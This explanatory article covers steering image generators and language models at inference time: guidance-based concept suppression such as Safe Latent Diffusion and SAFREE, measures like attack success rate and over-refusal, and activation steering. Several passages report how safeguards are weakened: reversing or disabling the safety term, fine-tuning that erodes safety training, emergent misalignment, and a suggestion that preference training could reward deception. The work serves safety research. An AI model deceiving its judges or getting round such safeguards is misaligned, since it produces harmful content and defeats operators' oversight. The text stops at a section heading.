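# Steering concepts at inference time in image generators and language models, and whether it can replace alignment training

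## How image and text generators work, and where they can be steered

Inference-time steering methods change what a trained AI model produces by intervening in its computation while it runs. They don't change the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. An operator might use steering to keep an image generator from drawing nudity or imitating a painter's style, or to make a chatbot less likely to flatter its user. Any such property of the output counts as a concept. The usual alternative, training-time alignment, shapes behaviour by changing the weights or the data used to learn them.

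An image generator revises a whole picture many times, while a language model writes one small piece of text at a time without revising earlier pieces, so steering takes different forms in each. But both work on long lists of numbers, and most steering methods add something to one of those lists or subtract something from it.

### From noise to a picture

The dominant image generators are diffusion models. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that such models could produce high-quality pictures. Their training procedure starts by spoiling a real picture with random noise:

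$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original picture, $\epsilon$ is noise drawn from a normal distribution, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises from 1 to 1,000, so almost nothing of the picture remains at the last step. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number and estimates $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the true $\epsilon$. The estimate is called the noise prediction, and much of the steering of image generators works by changing it.

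Generation reverses this process. The sampler starts from pure noise, feeds it to the network, subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, rescales the result slightly, mixes in a little fresh noise and repeats. With the settings of Ho and colleagues, the first of the thousand steps subtracts only about 2 percent of the predicted noise. A single big step would produce a blur, because pure noise is compatible with any picture and the network's best single estimate is blurry. Each small step narrows the possibilities, and the network then makes a new estimate from a slightly clearer picture. Later samplers need far fewer steps. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) gives about 50 as typical.

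The noise prediction also has a geometric meaning, which explains why arithmetic on it can steer a picture. As Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, put it, for a noisy picture $z$ with noise level $\sigma$:

$$e(z) \approx -\sigma\,\nabla_z \log p(z)$$

The gradient on the right points towards pictures that are more probable given the training data. The noise prediction points the opposite way, so subtracting it moves the unfinished picture towards more probable ones. Changing which pictures count as probable changes the direction of this move. For example, with the prompt "a dog in the snow", the subtraction moves the picture towards ones that fit the prompt.

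*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) made this practical for text prompts with two additions. The first was to compress each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, run the denoising there, and decode the result into pixels in a single pass. The second was to feed text into the denoising network. A text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the prompt into a list of vectors called the prompt embedding, with roughly one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Cross-attention layers inside the denoising network then compare each patch of the unfinished picture with every token and add a weighted mix of the tokens' information to that patch. This allows the word "hat" to affect mainly the region where a hat is forming. Stable Diffusion, the open model that Schramowski and colleagues used in their experiments,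 has this design.

Most leading text-to-image systems are now transformers that learn by flow matching, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). A flow-matching network predicts a velocity, the direction of the straight line between the finished picture and the noise, whereas older networks predict the noise itself. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) uses a derivation in which the velocity is a weighted sum of the current picture and the same probability gradient as above, so a method that adds and subtracts noise predictions has a direct counterpart for velocities. For the text encoder, early generators used CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, later ones used the language model T5, and the newest often use a general-purpose language model.

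### Classifier-free guidance

A diffusion model that merely receives the prompt as an input tends to follow it loosely. Ho and Salimans found a cheap way to tighten its grip. During training they hid the label or prompt at random from a share of the examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At each step of generation the sampler then runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

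$$e = e(\text{none}) + s\,[e(\text{prompt}) - e(\text{none})]$$

The guidance scale $s$ multiplies the term in brackets, which is the prompt's contribution. At $s = 0$, the prompt has no effect. At $s = 1$, the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1, it moves past that prediction, further from the one made without the prompt.

A noise prediction has thousands of coordinates, and the formula treats each one alike, so one is enough to see what happens. Suppose the network predicts 0.20 for that coordinate without the prompt and 0.30 with it, and let $s = 7.5$. Then

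$$e = 0.20 + 7.5 \times (0.30 - 0.20) = 0.95$$

The guided value is more than three times what the network predicted with the prompt. Had the prompt lowered the prediction to 0.10, the result would have been $0.20 - 0.75 = -0.55$, and the coordinate would have changed sign. Where the two predictions agree, guidance has no effect at any scale. Notation differs between papers. Ho and Salimans write $(1+w)\,e(\text{prompt}) - w\,e(\text{none})$, where $w = s - 1$, so $s = 7.5$ corresponds to $w = 6.5$.

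Guidance of this kind spread quickly. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, lists OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted it. Schramowski and colleagues give a usual range for $s$ of up to 20, and Zeng and colleagues use 12 in their baseline model. Stronger guidance makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety, and very high scales leave visible artifacts.

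Researchers only partly understand why the exaggeration works. If both noise predictions were exact, the bracket would be (up to sign and scale) the gradient of the probability that a viewer would assign to the prompt after seeing only the noisy picture. Subtracting it would then, by definition, make the picture fit the prompt better. But Ho and Salimans point out that real networks only estimate the noise, and the difference between two estimates is in general not the gradient of any classifier. Experiments support the bracket as a useful direction, but it isn't guaranteed to isolate only the prompt's meaning. The same caveat applies to a negative prompt, which names something unwanted and pushes the noise prediction away from it.

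### Where an image generator can be steered

The earliest place to intervene is the prompt embedding, before denoising begins. A method can compute which directions in the embedding correspond to a concept such as nudity and remove them from the prompt's vectors. It does this once per picture. Choi and Yoon argue that this worked better with CLIP than with newer encoders. CLIP keeps much of a word's meaning in the vector at that word's position, whereas a language model spreads the meaning of a sentence over all of its vectors, so the concept can't be removed from any single place.

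Methods can also steer a generator by correcting its noise prediction (or velocity) at every step, as negative prompts and the safety guidance of Schramowski and colleagues do. Such corrections usually rely on many small pushes adding up. Choi and Yoon work with a generator that finishes in four steps, so each push is liable to be either too weak to suppress the concept or so strong that it spoils the image. To get around this, their method edits the velocity with the help of a separate detector of unsafe images. Some fast models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell, have guidance built into their weights at a fixed strength, so the operator can't adjust it (*Haste Makes Waste?*, 2026).

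The third place to steer is inside the denoising network. Each layer holds activations, a vector of numbers for each patch of the picture. A method can alter these activations or the cross-attention that links them to the prompt. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022), an early example, edits pictures from Google's Imagen by altering the cross-attention while the model runs.

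Steering and training can act on the same parts of a model, so the location of an intervention does not show which of the two it is. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) surveys methods for suppressing concepts and groups them by whether they act on the text encoder, the cross-attention or the U-Net (the denoising network of older models). Many of these methods retrain the part they act on.

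### From a prompt to the next token

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the path between the two. The model first looks up a vector for each token. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part lets a position gather information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward part transforms each position's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, as in the compact form that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives:

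$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. After the last layer, the model normalises the activation at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 in a three-token vocabulary have probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The program running the model either picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

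Inner layers are a natural place to steer because every layer adds to a running sum. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the activation at one layer, such as layer 15, and it stays in the sum through to the final scores. Its full effect is hard to predict because layers 16 and up also take the altered activation as input and compute different updates from it. A vector meant to make the output more polite may therefore also change it in unintended ways.

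Language models can also be steered at the output, by shifting the scores or probabilities just before a token is chosen, without changing the activations. In the toy example, lowering the first token's score by 2 cuts its probability from 67 to 21 percent and makes the second token the most likely, at 58 percent. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, contrastive decoding, in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. It calculates the shifts by comparing two sets of probabilities, from two models or from one model given two different inputs. This closely resembles classifier-free guidance and similarly adds computation, because each token needs more than one pass through a model. Wehner and colleagues consider it superficial compared with changing the activations. That view is understandable, because a concept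 such as dishonesty belongs to a whole answer rather than to any single token.

### Training-time alignment

Training-time alignment changes how a model behaves by giving it different weights. Developers can filter the training data, as the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did to remove sexual images, though Schramowski and colleagues note that the data used to train its ready-made text encoder had not been filtered the same way. Developers can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to favour the kind that people chose. Concept erasure alters an image generator's weights so that it can no longer readily produce a particular concept, such as an artist's style. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues,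 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping the landscape through which the computation travels, and steering to deflecting its path. An operator can switch steering off between requests, whereas fine-tuning affects every user of the model, and undoing it requires the old weights or more training.

Some methods called "representation engineering" belong with training because they change the model's weights. Wehner and colleagues use the term for any method that finds a concept in the activations and then controls it, including methods that write the result into the weights.

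### How researchers measure success

A safeguard has to stop the unwanted output and leave the rest alone, and no one number captures both.

The attack success rate measures the stopping. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test suite for language models, defines it for $N$ test prompts $x_i$, a model $f$ and a forbidden behaviour $y$ as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

where the classifier $c$ returns 1 if the model's answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. If 30 of 200 adversarial prompts get through, the rate is 15 percent, and lower is safer. Research on images uses the same measure with an image classifier, such as a nudity detector, in the role of $c$.

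Success rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists four things that "success" can mean: a breach of policy, the absence of a refusal, useful help towards a prohibited goal, or a completed task. Some papers count single answers, and others count a prompt as successful if any of several attempts works. An attack that succeeds one time in ten has a rate of 10 percent on the first count and, with ten independent attempts, about 65 percent on the second. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites an earlier argument that comparing rates is unwarranted when the definitions differ. The classifier also makes mistakes. Schramowski and colleagues thought that false alarms might account for most of the images their detectors still flagged under the strongest safety setting.

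Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Measuring it helps show whether a low attack success rate comes from refusing too much, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, are well suited to testing it.

For image generators two measures of quality are standard. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector of features; FID then takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each set and computes

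$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. The value depends on the reference set. Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against the pictures their model had trained on and 5.24 against held-out ones, with the same model. FID also has nothing to do with prompts: a generator that answered every request for a cat with a splendid dog could score well, provided the whole set had the right mix.

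The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is how closely the vectors point in the same direction, so higher is better. (Schramowski and colleagues report a CLIP distance, for which lower is better.) When used to evaluate a safeguard, the score is meaningful only on harmless prompts. If someone asks for a nude and the steered generator draws a clothed figure, the score gets worse because the safeguard worked.

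### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about how far steering can replace training. Wehner and colleagues are the most hopeful. In the comparisons they collected, steering usually controlled a model's behaviour better than fine-tuning did, although they warn that most of those comparisons come from papers proposing steering methods. Ostermann and colleagues recommend changing the weights when a change should be global, lasting and valid across many inputs, and steering when it should be local or temporary. They see a place for both, and describe steering as "a modular mechanism" that needs verification and monitoring around it. Xie and colleagues argue against relying on filters for finished images, because users can get around them. They want to remove unsafe content from what the model can generate, and the remedies they survey include plug-in modules, edits to the prompt embedding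 and retraining.

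## The case for suppressing concepts by guidance in image generators

Xie and colleagues want unsafe content out of the generator altogether. Supporters of guidance would rather leave it in and use it. A model that can draw a nude has learned what nudity looks like, and an operator can use that knowledge to steer a picture away from nudity. On this view, nobody has to retrain the model or build a separate detector. A short text defines the unwanted concept, so the operator can change that text for each picture.

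Schramowski and colleagues made the case for suppressing concepts by guidance in 2023 with a method called Safe Latent Diffusion. They were encouraged by earlier research that had used language models to make the models' own output less toxic. They also had a practical reason, because the makers of Stable Diffusion had trained it on more than two billion captioned pictures from the web, including some that the dataset's creators had marked as possibly inappropriate. The released software had a checker that withheld offending pictures after generation, but operators could turn it off. On lexica.art, a public image site, Schramowski and colleagues got pictures that the checker would have withheld.

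### Negative prompts

The simplest form of guidance against a concept needs no new method. Classifier-free guidance compares the noise prediction made with the prompt to one made with an empty text. A negative prompt takes the place of the empty text:

$$e = e(\text{negative}) + s\,[e(\text{prompt}) - e(\text{negative})]$$

At $s = 7.5$, the negative prompt's noise prediction has a weight of $-6.5$ in the sum, in every coordinate and at every step. Some papers define the operation a little differently. *EGLOCE* (Ahn, Yoon and Baik, 2026), for example, keeps $e(\text{none})$ as the starting point and puts the negative prompt only inside the bracket.

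Schramowski and colleagues objected to negative prompts as a safeguard for two reasons. They found that negative prompts always produced a picture very different from the one the user would otherwise have got. They also noted that artists use negative prompts for their own purposes, such as keeping text or extra fingers out of a picture, and would lose that tool if the operator used the negative prompt for safety.

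### Safe Latent Diffusion, term by term

Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the empty text where it is and adds a third noise prediction, made with a text that describes what to avoid. The default text names twenty things, from hate and harassment to brutality and cruelty. The guided prediction is

$$e = e(\text{none}) + s\,[e(\text{prompt}) - e(\text{none}) - \gamma]$$

Without $\gamma$ this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The safety term $\gamma$ is the concept's own contribution, multiplied in each coordinate by a scale $\mu$:

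$$\gamma = \mu\,[e(\text{concept}) - e(\text{none})]$$

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min\big(1,\; s_S\,|e(\text{prompt}) - e(\text{concept})|\big) & \text{if } e(\text{prompt}) - e(\text{concept}) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\lambda$ selects the coordinates to correct. The intention is to act where the prompt is taking the picture towards the concept and to leave the others alone. The safety scale $s_S$ is usually in the hundreds or thousands, so nearly every selected coordinate reaches the cap of 1. (The paper prints "max" where the formula above has "min". But its text describes clipping the scale to avoid artifacts, and the code in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of the standard implementation, caps it at 1.)

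For example, suppose two coordinates both have $e(\text{none}) = 0$ and $e(\text{prompt}) = 0.40$. With $s = 7.5$, ordinary guidance gives 3.0 for each. Suppose also that the threshold is 0.01 and the safety scale is 1000.

| $e(\text{concept})$ | Ordinary guidance | Negative prompt | Safe Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 3.0 | 0.335 | −0.075 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 2.35 | 3.0 |

Where the concept's prediction is 0.41, the difference $0.40 - 0.41$ is below the threshold. The scale would be $1000 \times 0.01 = 10$ but is capped at 1, so the result is $7.5 \times (0.40 - 0.41) = -0.075$, which removes the prompt's push in that coordinate. Where the concept's prediction is 0.10, the difference is 0.30, well above the threshold, so the value stays at 3.0, whereas a negative prompt changes both coordinates.

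The rule only roughly captures the intention because it uses the signed difference between the two predictions. Suppose the prompt's prediction is −0.40 and the concept's is −0.45. The concept again pushes in the same direction as the prompt, and more strongly, but the difference is now +0.05, so the coordinate gets no correction. The capped formula also sets the scale to zero when the two predictions are identical, so a user who typed in the safety text word for word would in principle escape the guidance. These flaws may not matter much in practice, since a picture has thousands of coordinates and few users will type that text, but they show that the threshold is a heuristic and not a test for whether a coordinate "contains" nudity.

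Two further parts control timing. During a warm-up of up to 20 steps, the method computes the safety term but doesn't apply it, so that the overall composition can form first. Momentum then strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way. The method keeps a running average $\nu$ of past safety terms and adds a share of it to the current one:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,[e(\text{concept}) - e(\text{none})] + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta\,\nu_t + (1-\beta)\,\gamma_t$$

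If the correction before momentum is the same at every step, a momentum scale $s_m$ of 0.5 eventually doubles it. The momentum average also builds up during the warm-up, so if an image starts turning into something objectionable in those steps, the correction is stronger once guidance begins.

### The 2023 test

To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues built a set of prompts called I2P, for "inappropriate image prompts", which later papers still use. They searched lexica.art with 26 keywords in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword they collected the prompts behind up to 250 pictures, and they had 4,703 prompts after removing duplicates. Real users had written these prompts, and most looked innocent. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5 percent as toxic, so a filter for bad words would have caught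 very little.

They generated ten pictures for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two classifiers then judged the pictures: NudeNet, which looked for exposed genitalia, and Q16, which looks for a broad range of offensive content. A picture counted as inappropriate if either flagged it. The method had four settings:

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | Momentum scale | Share flagged | FID |
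|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | – | – | – | 0.39 | 14.43 |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | – | 0.18 | – |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 18.76 |

Different settings suit different users. The weak setting usually removed superficial blood splatters but might leave the nudity in an oil painting, which an adult artist may want but a child's parents may not. The medium setting tended to put a nude figure in a bikini, and the stronger settings in something more like a dress.

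Strong and Max did better than negative prompting, as Schramowski and colleagues write of their method, but Medium suppressed content no better than a negative prompt. The argument for Medium has to rest on how much of the original picture it preserves. Max is close to a negative prompt. With a threshold of 1.0 nearly every coordinate qualifies, and with a safety scale of 5000 nearly all of those reach the cap. Setting $\mu = 1$ everywhere turns the formula, momentum aside, into $e(\text{none}) + s\,[e(\text{prompt}) - e(\text{concept})]$, which is Ahn and colleagues' version of negative guidance. Schramowski and colleagues also remark in their 2023 paper that Max often behaved like a negative prompt.

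The 9 percent that remained at Max is hard to interpret because Schramowski and colleagues put the classifiers' false-alarm rate at about the same level. The true share may have been close to zero, but it couldn't be measured with these classifiers. Some prompts also did much worse than the average. If a user tried 25 prompts from the set, the worst would be expected to give 96 percent inappropriate pictures without a safeguard, and still 60 percent at Max. Some of those are false alarms too, since taking the worst of 25 magnifies them.

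Image quality, measured by FID, worsened from 14.43 with no safeguard to 18.76 at Max, while the match with harmless prompts barely changed. Schramowski and colleagues also asked people to compare pictures from the plain and guided models. Between 62 and 64 percent of the judgments rated the guided picture as equal or better in quality, and between 59 and 61 percent rated it as equal or better in matching the prompt. They concluded that users slightly preferred the guided pictures, but these percentages alone don't establish this because they count ties in favour of guidance. At Max, 36 percent of the judgments preferred the plain model's picture, and the other 64 percent include an unstated number of ties. A fuller breakdown does show preference shifting from indifference towards the guided pictures as the guidance got stronger. Schramowski and colleagues guessed that people liked the more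 cheerful content that guidance introduced, such as happy pets.

A separate experiment tested for nationality bias by generating 100 pictures for each of 50 countries, using the country's adjective followed by "body" as the prompt. Without guidance, an average of 35 percent of the pictures contained explicit nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75 percent. The training data explains this fairly directly. Of the 100 training pictures closest to the phrase "japanese body", 90 percent showed explicit nudity, against an average of 22 percent across the 50 countries. The Strong setting reduced Japan's figure to 12 percent and the average to 9.25 percent. But prompts that produced more nudity without guidance still tended to produce more with it (a rank correlation of 0.52), and Schramowski and colleagues concluded that guidance alone doesn't fully remove the bias.

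### Why keep the material in the training data

If guidance suppresses a concept by using the model's knowledge of it, then guidance can't work on a model that lacks that knowledge. For this reason, Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all potentially inappropriate material from training data. They expect this would damage a model's ability to recognise and avoid related material.

Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption. They didn't train a model on thoroughly cleaned data to see whether guidance stopped working. The closest test was Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose makers had partly filtered sexual images out of the training data. Guidance still worked on that model and combined well with the filtering. The argument also has a limit, since a model that had never learned to draw a concept wouldn't need guidance against it. It is strongest where unwanted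 images overlap with ones people want, such as medical illustrations, war photographs and classical paintings, because a developer can't cleanly remove one without the other. Schramowski and colleagues don't oppose curation, and they call for further work on datasets wherever guidance can't reliably control the risk.

They also acknowledge that keeping the knowledge is risky, because reversing the sign of the safety term would give a generator that produces mainly inappropriate pictures. An operator could also use the method to censor a model secretly, so they urged anyone deploying it to state which content it suppresses. The version documented in Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* makes this easy, because the concept list is a line of text that the operator can read and edit, and every batch of pictures comes with a record of the list in force. The same documentation explains that setting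 the safety scale below 1 switches the guidance off, so the safeguard works only if the operator wants it. Hugging Face has since deprecated the software, which people can still run but the company no longer tests.

### Removing the concept from the prompt

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the editable list but moves the main intervention to the prompt embedding. It represents a concept by the embeddings of several phrases, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. These embeddings span a subspace, and the matrix $P_C$ projects any vector onto it. The method then works in three stages.

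It begins by looking for the tokens responsible. For each token $i$, it averages the embeddings of all the other tokens in the prompt and measures how far this average lies from the concept subspace:

$$d_i = \lVert (I - P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i} \rVert$$

A token probably expresses the concept if removing it moves the rest of the prompt away from that concept. The method marks a token when the distance after its removal, $d_i$, exceeds the mean for the other tokens by more than 1 percent. Because the method uses embeddings rather than words, it can also detect the unreadable strings that some attacks produce.

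Next it replaces each marked token's vector $p_i$ with

$$p_i^{\text{safe}} = P_I\,(I - P_C)\,p_i$$

The factor $(I - P_C)$ deletes the part of the vector that lies in the concept subspace. If that subspace were the horizontal axis of a plane, the vector (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The factor $P_I$ then projects the result back into the space spanned by the prompt's own averaged embeddings, so that the denoising network receives something resembling a normal prompt. This second projection can bring back a little of the concept, so the final vector may not be entirely free of it. Yoon and colleagues also tried the cruder option of replacing marked tokens with empty ones, but this disrupted the prompt and made the pictures worse.

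Finally, the method uses the altered prompt for more denoising steps when the projection has changed the embedding more. The cut-off is $10 \times \text{sigmoid}(1 - \cos(p, p^{\text{proj}}))$, which can only fall between 5 and 9 steps, a narrow range. While the altered prompt is in use, another component weakens some of the broad, low-frequency features inside the denoising network.

Yoon and colleagues extend the idea of an editable list beyond the usual categories of harm. They point out that someone with post-traumatic stress disorder may find skyscrapers or deep-sea scenes distressing, and no developer will retrain a model for that one person. They also tried to remove Van Gogh's style and had GPT-4o, a model that can read images, name the artist of each picture. It recognised Van Gogh in 95 percent of cases with both the plain model and Safe Latent Diffusion at Medium, but in 35 percent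 with their method, SAFREE. With SAFREE, it also recognised the other artists less often, 85 percent of the time instead of 95. In the video generator CogVideoX, SAFREE cut the share of unsafe results on sexual prompts from 76 to 30 percent.

Training-free guidance does, however, slow the generation of each picture. On one graphics card, with 100 denoising steps, Yoon and colleagues measured about 9.8 seconds per picture for both SAFREE and Safe Latent Diffusion, against 6.8 seconds for a model whose weights had been edited to remove the concept. One editing method took about a second to apply. Fine-tuning with another took about 4,500 seconds, which the three seconds saved per picture would recover after roughly 1,500 pictures. Both are one-time steps for a given list of concepts to suppress, so guidance has the clear advantage when the list changes often. For a busy service with a fixed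 list, guidance may well take more computing time overall.

### The recipes of 2026

By 2026 it was well known that, with the basic method, a correction strong enough to block a concept the prompt strongly calls for would also damage pictures that needed no correction. The newer methods still leave the generator's weights unchanged, but they use the unfinished picture to estimate how much to correct, and where.

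Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, estimate at each step whether the concept is present at all. They do so with the noise predictions that the model has made anyway, by comparing two squared distances:

$$\lVert e(\text{prompt}) - e(\text{none}) \rVert^2 - \lVert e(\text{prompt}) - e(\text{concept}) \rVert^2$$

The score is high when the prompt has a large effect and that effect resembles the concept. In the worked example above, the coordinate with $e(\text{concept}) = 0.41$ would add about 0.16 to the score and the one with 0.10 would add 0.07. The method weights the scores, sums them over the steps so far and adds an estimate based on the predicted finished picture. It changes nothing unless the total exceeds a chosen limit, in which case it subtracts the concept's direction with a weight proportional to the excess. Finding the smallest change that brings the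 score back to the limit takes one line of algebra, so it needs little computation. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply this change by a factor above 1 because that made the removal more robust.

An earlier method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, set its weight by the estimated odds that the concept was present. Choi and colleagues object that odds rise steeply as the probability nears 100 percent. The odds are 9 to 1 at a probability of 90 percent and 99 to 1 at 99 percent, so a small error in the estimated probability becomes a large error in the correction.

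Broad concepts pose a separate difficulty because a single text has to represent scenes that look nothing like one another. "Violence", for example, covers bloodshed, gunfights and riots. *When Safety Collides* (2026) computed a safety direction for each category of harm and found that the directions conflict, both in methods that act on the prompt and in those that act on the noise prediction. That counts against putting twenty harms into one list, as Safe Latent Diffusion does by default.

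*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) handles a broad concept by splitting it into typical forms. The method generates pictures from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the concept is present, computes the differences between the pictures' CLIP embeddings, and clusters these differences. For each cluster, it optimises a set of artificial token vectors that works like a negative prompt. When a user enters a prompt, the method picks the closest of these prototypes, or none if nothing is close enough. On I2P, Q16 flagged 5.2 percent of the pictures made with this method, compared with 8.8 percent for SAFREE and 35.6 percent for the plain model. Adding a concept doesn't require training the generator, but it takes hundreds of prompts, several pictures for each and a round of optimisation, which is much more work than adding a word to a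 list.

Ahn and colleagues drop a different part of the original idea, its reliance on the generator's own knowledge. At each step, their method estimates the finished picture and uses CLIP to measure how well it matches the unwanted concept and the prompt. It then adjusts the unfinished picture several times to match the concept less and the prompt more. The gains depend on what the method is combined with. Adding it to Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the failure rate on I2P only from 0.396 to 0.374, while FID improved from 18.77 to 17.40.

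*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) attributes the earlier methods' problems to using one text for four purposes: to define what to avoid, detect when it is appearing, set the direction of the correction and decide when to apply it. This works when the unwanted content is explicit. When that content is mixed with harmless content, as in a prompt for an underwear advertisement, the text doesn't reliably indicate what should stay. The paper's method is an add-on to existing ones that separates the four functions. At each step, it generates a direct correction and a milder one that protects the rest of the prompt. It discards any correction that overlaps too much with the user's legitimate request, then applies the remaining one with the most evidence, or nothing if none remains. It lowered FID from 36.47 to 32.68 when added to Safe Latent Diffusion and from 25.29 to 20.95 when added to SAFREE,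 and blocked more adversarial prompts. The CLIP score fell by about 0.6 in both cases, so the images matched harmless prompts slightly less well.

The most elaborate of these recipes corrects the picture region by region. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, replace the list of words with a "concept pack". The pack divides a concept into families and pairs the harmful keywords of each family with safe ones, for instance "naked body" with "clothed person". It can also hold example pictures. Guidance starts only when the prompt's direction and the concept's direction are sufficiently aligned, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The model's cross-attention then shows which regions of the picture correspond to which family, and the method assigns each region to the best match. Within a region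 it applies

$$e_{\text{safe}} = e_{\text{guided}} + s_h\,M\,\big([e(\text{safe}) - e(\text{none})] - [e(\text{harm}) - e(\text{none})]\big)$$

where $M$ is a mask for the region and $s_h$ the strength. So the picture moves towards a specified alternative as well as away from the harm, and the background can stay largely as it was.

Kil and colleagues tested this on the 60 prompts in each I2P category that Q16 scored as most toxic. A vision-language model judged the pictures, because yes-or-no classifiers can pass a picture that has collapsed into noise. Its judgments agreed with people's 83 percent of the time. An average of 73.6 percent of the pictures were acceptable when the method targeted one category at a time, and 73.1 percent when it targeted all seven at once. SAFREE fell from 54.5 to 41.9 percent under the same change, and the plain model scored 35.0 percent. Timing mattered most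 in this design, as the single-category average dropped to 63.8 percent when guidance was on at every step. Averaging the families back into one concept instead lowered it to 67.6 percent.

These figures are for hard prompts and count partly unsafe pictures as acceptable. Even so, illegal activity reached only 46.7 percent when it was the sole target. Operators can edit a pack as freely as the old list, and Kil and colleagues found that packs with very little in them still worked. However, each new concept needs its own pack and some calibration.

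## The case for steering language models through their activations

Like guidance in image generators, steering in language models draws on what the model has already learned. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. A simple classifier that read the model's activations could tell whether an answer was true 40 percentage points more often than the model itself gave true answers. Part of that gap arises because the classifier only had to choose between "true" and "false", so it would have scored 50 percent by guessing. Still, the activations clearly held information that the model didn't use in its answers, and steering is a way to get the model to use it.

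Supporters also argue that alignment training takes a lot of resources and that its effects don't go deep. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that fine-tuning and preference training need computing power, carefully chosen data and often a second model to score the answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) call the resulting alignment brittle and shallow. They cite evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and that later fine-tuning can weaken it even when the new data is harmless. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can also make a model misbehave in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues add that preference training rewards a model for pleasing its judges, and that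 some form of deception might be a good way to do that.

A steering vector acts on every token of an answer. An operator can make one from a few hundred examples or fewer, then double, halve or remove it between requests. Even *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which examines why the method fails, lists among its advantages that it needs little data and little compute to run.

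Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, suggest that steering could bring out abilities that no prompt can reach. They imagine a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. The model might have the abilities needed to write eloquent mathematics but give such text a very low probability because its training data contained none. Adding vectors for eloquence and mathematics might still produce it. They offer this as speculation and doubt that steering could give a model a new skill.

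### Making a steering vector

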